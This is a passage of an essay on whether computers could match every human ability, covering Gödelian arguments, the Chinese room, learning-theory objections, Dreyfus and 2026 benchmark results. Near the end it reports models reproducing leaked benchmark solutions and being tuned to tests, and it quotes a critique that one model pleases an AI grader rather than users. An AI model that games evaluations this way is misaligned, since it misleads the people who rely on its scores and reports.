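5. The mathematician can therefore see a truth that the machine cannot prove, and the machine doesn't capture all of her reasoning after all.

The same reasoning applies to any other machine, so Lucas concluded that minds are "essentially different from machines".

The standard reply is that step 4 omits a condition. The mathematician has shown that *if F is consistent*, G is true, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she also has to know that F is consistent. She might know this about a simple system she has studied from the outside. But F is supposed to capture all her reasoning about arithmetic, so she would have to know that this reasoning could never lead to a contradiction.

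People are in no position to know that their own mathematical reasoning is consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a system from which he hoped to derive arithmetic, using axioms that seemed true to him. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction. Gödel also proved that no consistent formal system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Neither the machine nor the mathematician can establish their own consistency, so the argument doesn't show a difference between them.

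Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* reproduces a summary of a version developed by the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, in which a mathematician supposes that a formal system, F, captures her reasoning powers. She knows that her reasoning is sound, so F must be sound, and so must the larger system, F′, that she gets by adding the assumption that she is F. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that sentence, so F can't have captured her reasoning. This version relies on her knowing that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it never proves anything false. That is even harder to establish than consistency, which only requires that her reasoning never contradict itself.

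Lucas also cannot assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" without contradicting himself, though everyone else can see that it is true and say so. This is no reason to think that he is less intelligent than everyone else, so our ability to see that a machine's Gödel sentence is true is no reason to think that the machine is less intelligent than we are.

Megill argues in *Are We Paraconsistent?* that the Lucas argument shows at most that either people aren't Turing machines or their reasoning doesn't follow classical logic, in which anything follows from a contradiction. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls the argument "a thoroughly dead horse".

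Rapaport (2022) argues in *Will AI Succeed?* that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of human thinking is uncomputable, and that no such proof has been generally accepted. He is right that this leaves no known logical barrier, but it doesn't prove that a computer could match every human ability. The case for that still depends on physics.

### Could brains use uncomputable physics?

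There are well-defined problems that no ordinary computer can solve. The most famous is the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop or run for ever. No program gets the answer right in every case. If a brain relied on a physical process that solved problems like this, an ordinary computer couldn't reproduce it.

Logic doesn't rule out such processes. Suppose a machine takes one minute on its first step, half a minute on its second, a quarter of a minute on its third, and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, it completes infinitely many steps in two minutes. It could solve the halting problem by running a program and recording whether it stopped within the two minutes. Nobody knows how to build a machine that speeds up without limit, and known physics gives no reason to expect one.

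The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some less fanciful cases. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying a standard equation of physics can start from a computable state and then behave in a way no computer can approximate. It is still unknown whether such a starting state is physically possible. More recently, Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved that no general method can decide whether certain quantum materials have a gap between their lowest energy level and the next. Cubitt acknowledges that the models in the proofs are rather artificial.

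Neither result concerns anything a brain is known to do. Penrose, however, claims that brains rely on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Even if the brain were a quantum computer, an ordinary computer could do the same computations, though it might take vastly longer, so his claim requires physics that goes beyond both kinds of computer. His main reason for expecting to find such physics in the brain is the argument from Gödel's theorem, and if that argument fails, little else supports the claim.

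Chalmers replies that even if Penrose is right, engineers could build an artificial system that uses the same quantum processes. This reply defends the possibility of artificial intelligence, but not the claim that a computer could match any human ability, because a machine with a component that uses uncomputable physics would be more than a universal computer.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle raised a different kind of objection in 1980. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of rules in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't know what they mean. Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so he concluded that running a program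 isn't enough for understanding.

One common reply is that Searle is like a single part of a brain, and that the whole system of man, rules and symbols understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that there would then be two systems in one head, one that understands only English and one that understands Chinese. Chalmers thinks that anything that reproduced the computational structure of a human brain, and not just its outputs, would also reproduce its understanding and consciousness.

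The claim that a computer could match any human ability doesn't depend on who is right about Searle's Chinese room, because the thought experiment begins by supposing that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. In a 1992 book, Searle said that a computer could "demonstrably" simulate the operations of the brain. He mistakenly thought that this followed trivially from Church's thesis, but his statement shows that he wasn't denying that a computer could give such answers.

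Simulating an activity sometimes produces the real thing. Rapaport points out that a computer programmed to compose in the style of Bach really does write music, whether or not the music is any good. Likewise, a simulated mathematician can produce a real proof, and a simulated translator a real translation. Searle's supporters often say that a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, but cognitive abilities, when we judge them by their results, are more like composing music than like a storm.

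If understanding or experience counts among the things humans do, the argument from physics needs a further premise, that running the right program is enough to produce it. If that premise is false, a machine might comfort a grieving person as well as any friend could and yet feel nothing. Testing its behaviour wouldn't show whether it understands or feels anything, and neither would making it faster or more precise, since Searle wouldn't learn any Chinese by looking up the rules more quickly.

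Many people who study the question think computers could have experiences. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts in fields such as philosophy, AI research and forecasting. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that a computer system with subjective experience is possible in principle, and considered brain simulations the most promising kind. The survey probably over-represents people who already took the idea seriously, so it is better evidence that some experts take the view seriously than that the view is true.

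### A possibility with no date, cost or method

Saying that a program is possible can mean very little. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation only by looking up stored replies. A person could have only a finite number of conversations in a lifetime, and a program can store any finite list. A large enough table could therefore match anyone's conversation, even if Penrose were right about the physics of the brain.

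But nobody could build the table, because there are 10<sup>300</sup> possible 100-word messages from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Someone would also have to know every good reply already to fill it in.

The argument from physics improves greatly on the table, because a brain fits inside a skull and a description of one would be far smaller than the table. But it still assumes that the computer has as much time and memory as it needs, however much that is. A simulation that took a year to respond to a warning would not match a human ability in any useful sense. Computer scientists have proposed a stronger thesis, that an ordinary computer can do anything another physical device can do without taking enormously longer, but quantum computers may be counterexamples.

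The argument also leaves open who could write the program, and when. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is wholly physical but expect that nobody will ever write the program, because they think people can never obtain the models of the brain it would need.

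## Whether such a machine can be built in practice

Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about mathematical models and, they write, "is not a claim about computational speed or hardware". A computer carries out an algorithm, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model. If nobody can obtain a good enough model of human intelligence, a faster computer will not make up for the lack of one.

Their paper of October 2026 argues roughly as follows:

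1. Human intelligence comes from a *complex system*, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Nobody can write down equations that reproduce such a system, because nobody could find the right equations or measure the starting conditions.
3. Training a program on data is the alternative, but it is reliable only if future cases resemble past ones.
4. Complex systems are *non-ergodic*, so future cases will not resemble past ones closely enough.
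5. Therefore nobody will ever have a model that reproduces human intelligence.

A complex system, in the technical sense used here, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and evolves, so no fixed list of possible states covers everything it might do. Having many parts isn't enough to make a system complex. On this account, a nuclear reactor is merely complicated while it works properly and becomes complex when it gets out of control.

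### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

A process is *ergodic* if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, rolling one die 6,000 times gives an average of about 3.5, and so does rolling 6,000 dice once.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble from Ole Peters. Each player starts with £100 and tosses a fair coin every round. Heads multiplies the player's money by 1.5, and tails by 0.6. The average multiplier is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round.

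But a player who gets one head and one tail ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original sum, a loss of 10% over two rounds, or about 5% a round. After two rounds the four equally likely results are £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, yet three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is over £13,000 because a few players win enormous sums, while a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has about 52 pence.

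The gamble shows that an average over many people can be badly misleading about any one of them, but not that non-ergodic processes are impossible to model. A coin and two multipliers describe this one completely, and anyone who watched a few hundred rounds could work out the rule and predict what would happen to a typical player. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example doesn't carry over to real complex systems, which they think lack the recurrent patterns a model needs.

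So the argument depends on how much pattern there is in human life, and there seems to be plenty. Objects will fall tomorrow as they did today, and people will use nearly the same grammar. Landgrebe and Smith accept some of this. They count language models as workable partial models that get syntax mostly right, but they deny that anyone could model the whole.

### When the future differs from the training data

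Developers usually estimate how well a trained program will work by measuring its errors on a sample of cases. The estimate is trustworthy if future cases come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case turns up as often as it did in the sample. A spam filter that learned from last year's emails may fail when spammers change their wording. In Landgrebe and Smith's view, human life is always changing in this way, so good results in training never guarantee good results later.

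They are right about the guarantee, but a program can succeed without one. Suppose two children learn addition from sums with numbers below 1,000, and then have to add numbers in the millions. If one memorised the answers and the other learned to carry digits, only the second will succeed. Both face the same change in the data, so to predict which child will fail, we also need to know what each one learned.

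People have no guarantee of coping with something new either. Doctors who qualified before 2020 had trained without seeing a case of Covid-19. They relied on what they knew about viruses and lungs, made some mistakes, and learned from them. An argument that machines can't cope with something new because they learn from a finite past would also apply to these doctors.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and this is what they mean by intelligence. They also deny that the brain is any kind of computer, so they don't accept its success as evidence that a program could succeed. This answer describes a human ability but doesn't explain why a program couldn't have it. The doctors also had years of preparation, though not for that disease.

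### Does anyone need a model of the brain?

The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport reviewed the book in which Landgrebe and Smith first set out their case. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), he says they assume that human-level intelligence can be engineered only by emulating the human brain in software. In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith point out that an exact physical model would need the initial state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, which nobody could measure.

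But engineers may not need to copy a brain to reproduce its abilities. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who remarked in 1977 that people still didn't understand feathers but could fly. More recently, engineers built translation programs by training them on translated texts, without first finding out what happens in a translator's head.

Landgrebe and Smith consider this route. A theorem shows that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous relation between inputs and outputs, over a limited range, as closely as anyone wants. They accept the theorem but reply that it doesn't guarantee that training will find the right parameters, and that it covers only relations that stay fixed. Both points are correct. But their case against trained networks then depends on changing data, and the difficulty of measuring a brain no longer matters to it.

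Rapaport also objects that Landgrebe and Smith demand too much. They want a self-driving car to have the reliability of a mathematical proof. He thinks what matters is whether such cars have fewer serious accidents in total than human drivers. Landgrebe and Smith mention programs that miss a pun or respond to a cry for help with a routine question, and he points out that people sometimes do the same. All models leave things out, including the ones in people's heads, and a creature that tried to take account of everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

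They reply that their argument does not rely on perfection. They say we can't even model how a foraging parrot masters a new situation at its first attempt, so we have no idea how to emulate intelligence at any level of exactness. That may well be true of parrots, but it describes only what people know now, and they are arguing that AGI is impossible for ever.

Rapaport's criticism is strongest here. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith assert that there could be no mathematics that models these systems, but support only the weaker claim that nobody knows any. They compare their result to the proof that no program can solve the halting problem. That proof shows that assuming such a program exists leads to a contradiction, whereas their evidence about complex systems is past failures and the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer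 ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus, which their descendants went on to invent.

They respond that human mathematics can describe only regularities, and that this limit probably comes from human biology. This is an interesting conjecture about people's mathematical talent, but a conjecture isn't enough to justify calling such a machine impossible.

Rapaport compares the whole argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. But in 2023 he doubted that neural networks alone would be enough, and suggested combining them with hand-written programs for common sense, or raising a machine among people as Turing had proposed.

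### A prediction about new material

Landgrebe and Smith make a testable prediction. They expect machines to fail on data that researchers keep out of training and continually replace, because the machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". A token is a word or part of a word.

Taken literally, the prediction is already false. Far more 100-word messages are possible than any training data could hold, so almost every long message a language model receives is absent from its training data. Models answer such messages all the time. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that models still achieve measurable, though more modest, results on tests designed to keep the answers out of the training data.

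They may mean that machines will fail on new *kinds* of material. That claim is more plausible, but it is harder to test because someone has to decide what counts as a new kind. A fair test would use tasks with rules that people invented after the machines' training ended. Humans who had never seen the tasks would attempt them too, and the organisers would replace the tasks before companies could train on them. If machines kept doing about as well as the humans across many sorts of task, the prediction would be wrong. If they stayed far behind year after year, that would be some evidence for it.

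The organisers would have to define "new" before seeing the results. Otherwise, anyone could explain away a machine's success by saying the task must have resembled something in its training data. Much of the paper criticises existing tests, but Landgrebe and Smith accept that a flawed test doesn't show that a machine lacks an ability.

### A theorem about learning to behave like people

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that human thinking is a form of computation. But they argue, based on the theory of how long computations take, that nobody could reproduce it by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

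They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train a program to behave like a human. She can draw examples from a source that pairs situations with things people might do in them. The authors make her job much easier than a real engineer's:

- The examples contain no errors.
- She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- A program that would do the job certainly exists.
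- She needs only a reasonable chance of finding a program that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would.

Van Rooij and colleagues offer a proof that even this is *intractable*, meaning that the work grows far too quickly as the situations become more complicated. Suppose describing a situation takes *n* binary digits. If a method needs *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, 100 digits take 10,000 steps, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. If it needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, 100 digits take about 10<sup>30</sup>, and a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more digits in the same time.

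The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies a stream of questions with yes-or-no answers and promises that either a short, fast program gets every answer right, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is *NP-hard*, meaning that an efficient method for solving it would also give efficient methods for a large family of other problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist.

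Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. She could give it the puzzle's questions as "situations" and the answers as "behaviours", then test the resulting program on fresh questions. If the program beat chance, she would know that a perfect program existed, and if it didn't, even after many attempts, she could be nearly certain that none did. Her method would therefore solve the puzzle efficiently. Nobody can do that, so according to the paper, no such learning method exists.

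They infer that any system people make in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call current systems "decoys" that seem human until someone tests them rigorously.

### Is human behaviour that hard to learn?

The flaw is in the step where Dr. Ingenia gives her method the puzzle. According to Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, that step works only if her method can learn from *any* source of data that a computer can sample efficiently. But she only needs a method that can learn from human behaviour, and it might do that very well and still be useless on Hirahara's questions. The proof therefore shows that no efficient method can learn every pattern that a short, fast program could produce, and computer scientists already knew that some such patterns are too hard to learn.

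Guerzhoy supports this with an example. Nothing in the mathematics describes people, so one could replace "human behaviour" throughout with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection used to test image recognition. The proof would then show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, but neural networks have been learning to do it since 2012. It would even show that a computer can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

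Real data are easier because they contain structure. Records of chess games, for example, contain only legal moves. A learning method can also have an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to look for some patterns before others. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet looked for the same small visual features in every part of a picture, which suits photographs. As with the mushrooms, learning is easier for a method that only has to work in our world than for one that must work in every possible world.

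One could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes the hard patterns too, because people can carry out any algorithm with pencil and paper. For instance, a person could encrypt messages by hand with a secret key, and no learner could predict the results. Guerzhoy replies that this isn't a natural or interesting task for a machine to learn. Another person without the key couldn't predict the results either, so a machine that failed would be no worse than a human. The task might become easy if the training data included the key and the steps of the encryption.

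Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour efficiently. Nobody has a mathematical description of human behaviour precise enough to prove that they can or that they can't. The theorem also concerns imitation, and a machine doesn't have to imitate people to match their abilities. A chess program can become stronger than any human by playing against itself.

### Dreyfus and bodily skill

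Decades earlier, the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers would fail because human skill doesn't consist of following rules. When he published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, most AI researchers were trying to write down the facts and rules that people were supposed to use in thinking, whereas Dreyfus thought that experts mostly don't use rules.

For example, a driving instructor may tell a learner to change gear at a certain speed. An experienced driver changes gear by the sound and feel of the car, usually while thinking about something else, and may be unable to say what the rule is. So on Dreyfus's view, experts don't just follow the beginner's rules faster.

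He also argued that rules can't determine when they apply. On an icy hill, a driver should ignore the rule about gears, and a further rule about ice would have its own exceptions. He thought people notice what matters without an endless supply of rules because they have bodies and needs and have spent their lives dealing with the world.

This was a powerful criticism of hand-written rules as a way of reproducing everyday skill, but it was weaker as an argument about computers in general, because a program can match an expert's skill without working the way the expert does. Dreyfus stressed in 1965 how badly computers played chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to a program called MacHack.

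A trained neural network doesn't rely on the kind of rules Dreyfus criticised. Its program contains rules for doing arithmetic with the network's parameters, but none about gears or ice. Whatever the network has learned about driving is spread across those parameters, and its makers may be no better at stating it than the experienced driver is at stating what he knows. In later work, some of it with his brother Stuart, Dreyfus accepted that networks avoided his objection to rules, but doubted that they would generalise from examples in ways that made sense to people. He thought a network might need a brain-like structure and something like a human body and human needs to do that.

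Language models are strong evidence against Dreyfus's argument about bodies, at least for work with text. They have no bodies, but they generalise well enough to finish tasks that take an expert a working week. A defender of Dreyfus could reply that the models learned from the writing of people with bodies, which is full of what those people learned through having them. That is probably true, but it would mean that a machine can get much of the benefit of a body without having one.

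Physical skill is harder to get from text. Landgrebe and Smith make a claim close to Dreyfus's original one, that a practical intelligence below the level of consciousness underlies the rest of human intelligence, and that suitable training data for it could never exist. They go too far in ruling out such data permanently. People can't put most of this skill into words, but cameras and sensors can record their movements, and a robot can produce its own data by practising. Engineers have already trained legged robots to walk by trial and error in simulation. Learning to put a needle in a vein would be harder, because simulated skin may not behave like real skin, and few patients would let an untrained robot practise on them.

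## What tests of current AI show about its range

Some researchers think machines already match people. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that today's language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards.

Under one informal definition, a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. It doesn't have to be perfect or master every field, since no person meets those standards, and it doesn't have to work the way a brain does. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because it is superhuman at only one thing.

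Chen and colleagues divide their evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest, named after Turing's test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. The group judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers. In a 2025 experiment at UC San Diego, for example, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they correctly identified the actual humans.

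The step from this evidence to the conclusion is an inference to the best explanation. If a stranger talks sensibly, passes hard exams and solves unfamiliar problems, the best explanation is that she is intelligent, and we accept it without first examining her brain. Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines the same way.

### Whether the same behaviour is the same evidence

The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but says the inference has to use everything else we know. A quick look is normally enough to tell that fruit in a grocery is real, but it wouldn't be if you knew that people had been making convincing imitations. We know that engineers built language models to produce text like ours, so he thinks such text is weaker evidence of intelligence when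 it comes from a model.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes to be compared by their outputs. In his view, only the human mind is a black box. Engineers know that a language model works by statistically predicting the next token, and he thinks this explains its behaviour without reference to intelligence. To establish AGI, he would want evidence of behaviour that this mechanism couldn't fully explain.

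No computer could provide that evidence, because its program and input always account for what it does. A mathematician would still be intelligent if neuroscientists explained all her behaviour in terms of nerve cells. "Predicting the next token" describes what training rewards but doesn't specify what goes on inside a network that predicts well. The best way to predict the last line of a proof may be to work out the proof. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature article, says that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

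Maudlin's objection is better. If a person passes medical exams, we can safely assume that they can also count the chairs in a room and tell when a patient is joking, because these abilities go together in people. Language models learned very differently, so a model that passes the same exams might fail at something much easier. The claim that AI could match humans is about what machines can do, so it depends heavily on whether we can infer untested abilities from tested ones, and not on whether we call the result intelligence.

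Other commenters on Daily Nous pointed to abilities that the three tiers leave out. Will Conner thinks general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues concede that present models don't do this, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Conner finds this reply much too quick. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then dismiss physical tasks as a human-centred bias. He is right that these positions are inconsistent. How much this matters depends on how many tasks a machine can miss under the "almost" in their definition.

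### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Both companies benefit if customers and investors believe this. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

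Huang had said earlier in the year that AGI existed, according to R&D World, but he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. At about the same time, Brockman thought he was "70 to 80% there".

In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviews three researchers who have worked on AGI for decades and disagree about whether it has arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks it arrived with the first large language models, which were bad at most things but could attempt almost anything in words. Joscha Bach thinks it hasn't arrived, because a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet first. Ben Goertzel finds that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

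Goertzel's remark applies the everyday belief to a single system. It may be true of the work he gives Astra, but it is harder to believe of everything Astra can do, since OpenAI reports that Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced problems from many areas of mathematics.

The AGI Society, which says that no generally accepted test for AGI exists, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. In Wozniak's coffee test, a machine must go into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. In the robot student test, it must enrol at a university and earn a degree, and in Nilsson's employment test, it must do the jobs people are paid for. Astra had results in reasoning, using a computer, browsing, software, cybersecurity, science and professional work, but nobody had directly evaluated some of the other abilities that the proposed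 tests cover. The society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain.

In the same month, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, but the society points out that a different, unreleased model found it. If one system finds a proof and another is good at office work, it doesn't follow that any single system can do both.

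### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest of any test to measuring how well a model copes with something new. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, and consists of 135 small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to try some moves, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win. The games require only very basic knowledge, so a model gets little direct help from having read a great deal.

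The score depends on the number of moves. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the formula used at the launch in March 2026. The standard for each game was the second-best of ten people playing it for the first time, and a model's score on a level was

(human moves ÷ model's moves)²,

up to a maximum of 100%. If the person needed 10 moves and the model needed 20, the model scored 25%. If it needed 100, it scored 1%. Time spent thinking cost nothing, so a fast computer couldn't get a good score by trying everything. People had solved every game, but the best models scored below 1%.

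*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that six months later Astra scored 62.7% with the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game, and 99.9% with another. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and the rest of its reasoning disappeared between requests, much as if a person kept forgetting the game and had to rely on her notebook. The other harness used OpenAI's own features to preserve the reasoning and condense long histories.

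The standard harness is useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. But the human players kept their memories between moves, so the 99.9% is the fairer comparison with people.

Extra software can also make a score meaningless. When researchers ran Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with a harness built by hand for one game, it scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, because the people who built the harness had already done the hard part. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rules out software made for the benchmark but allows general settings that every customer can use. Preserved reasoning seems to be allowed under this rule, since it contains only what the model worked out itself.

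Later models have repeated the result. The table combines scores from these articles, ARC Prize's *Results* page, and Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Best published score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
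| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

With its reasoning preserved, the September version of Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people, even after learning to win. This result partly answers Bach. Astra learned these games with less experience of them than people had, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

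ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games are small, the same move in the same position always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal. Most of life has none of these features. ARC Prize's next test, planned for early 2027, is meant to measure whether models can come up with original ideas.

### How a score can mislead

Like a student who has seen the exam paper, a model can score well on a test without understanding the subject. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real faults in public software. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. According to Landgrebe and Smith, OpenAI's audit found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. In a separate study of multiple-choice tests, researchers hid one of the wrong options and found that some models could guess what it was. It is hard to see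 how they could do that unless the questions had been in their training data.

In the same audit, OpenAI's staff examined 138 test problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the test's checks rejected fixes that worked. Landgrebe and Smith use the audit to argue against inferring ability from scores, but rejecting working fixes made the models look worse than they were. The 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole test, because the auditors looked only at problems the model had failed, where flaws were most likely.

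A later version, SWE-bench Pro, includes private software that models can't have seen. Leading models scored about 23% on it at first, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older test. Leaked answers probably explain some of that difference, but nobody can say how much because, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, the newer test's tasks are also longer and harder.

Companies can also tune a model to a test without seeing any of the questions. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, nearly four times the previous record, but Anthropic had developed the model after the test's format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this score with the model's results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, where Opus 5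 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In one game that combined rules in an unusual way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8.

A specialized program can score well even on a test designed to measure general ability. ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, uses static puzzles instead of games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the winning score in that year's competition as 24%. In 2026, a network with only 76 million parameters, far too few for a capable general-purpose language model, scored about 36% on the public leaderboard. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because they come from different sets of puzzles. However, a network that small clearly can't do most of what people do.

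These doubts don't fully explain the results. Landgrebe and Smith attribute good scores to training data that contain much of the test material. But leaked answers can't explain a proof that nobody had found before, and they probably don't explain success on ARC Prize's unpublished games, where models from three companies now score over 97%. Tuning may explain part of that success. But a model that practises on some games and then does well at others has learned something that carries over, as people do when they practise. The Witness results suggest that in July this learning carried over less far than the ARC-AGI-3 scores alone implied.

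Current models can learn unfamiliar rules and apply them, at least in small worlds with clear goals. This does not show that they can do most of what people do at work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* criticizes GPT-6.2 Astra for often failing to work out what the user wanted, even though it solves extremely hard problems and is good at pleasing an AI grader.

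### Paid work

GPT-6 Astra scored lower on tests that resemble office work. OpenAI reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (using ordinary computer programs), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam (professional assignments with several steps), and 41.4% on AutomationBench. According to OpenAI figures cited in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the November version scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam.

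These percentages don't show how far the model is from human performance, because a skilled person might also score well below 100%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that designers often choose a benchmark's difficulty to separate new models from old ones. Designers also tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* avoids both problems by comparing AI's work with finished work that a professional was paid for. It includes 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, in fields such as animation, architectural plans, sound editing and data analysis. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Human experts compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

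When the index began in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached about 16%, nearly twice the score of the next best model. That is very fast progress, but Fable 5 still failed about five projects in six. The result predates Astra and Fable 5.2, so it probably understates what the best models can do now.

The early agents often failed in obvious ways. Nearly half of the failed projects looked amateurish, and over a third were incomplete, with missing files or videos that stopped too soon. In some designs, a house changed from one view to the next. In many of these cases, the agent failed to look at the finished product and notice that something was wrong.

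This is a hard test for a single system because each project compares its work with that of a specialist in that kind of work. The projects come from 23 of Upwork's categories. If they were spread evenly, a freelancer who could meet the standard only in her own category would complete about 4% of them. Fable 5's range is therefore impressive compared with one typical person's, although it usually does worse than the professional a client would hire for a given project.

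The index also favours AI more than most jobs would. It leaves out physical work and anything that requires talking to the client, so the brief has to contain everything the worker needs to know. In real work, finding out what the client wants can be the hardest part.

The research group Epoch AI gave models its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. By October 2026, the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had earned an average of 65% of the marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the two newest, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

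In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI and work, similarly judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. From a single request, it worked out how to turn a small keyboard into a games console, though he could find no public instructions for doing so, and wrote six games for it. But he finds that it still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks. He also says that considering only computer tasks leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

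### Robots and Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer play draughts as well as an adult, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He explained this observation, now known as Moravec's paradox, by noting that perception and movement have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Our brains contain much more machinery for walking than for algebra, so we find walking easier.

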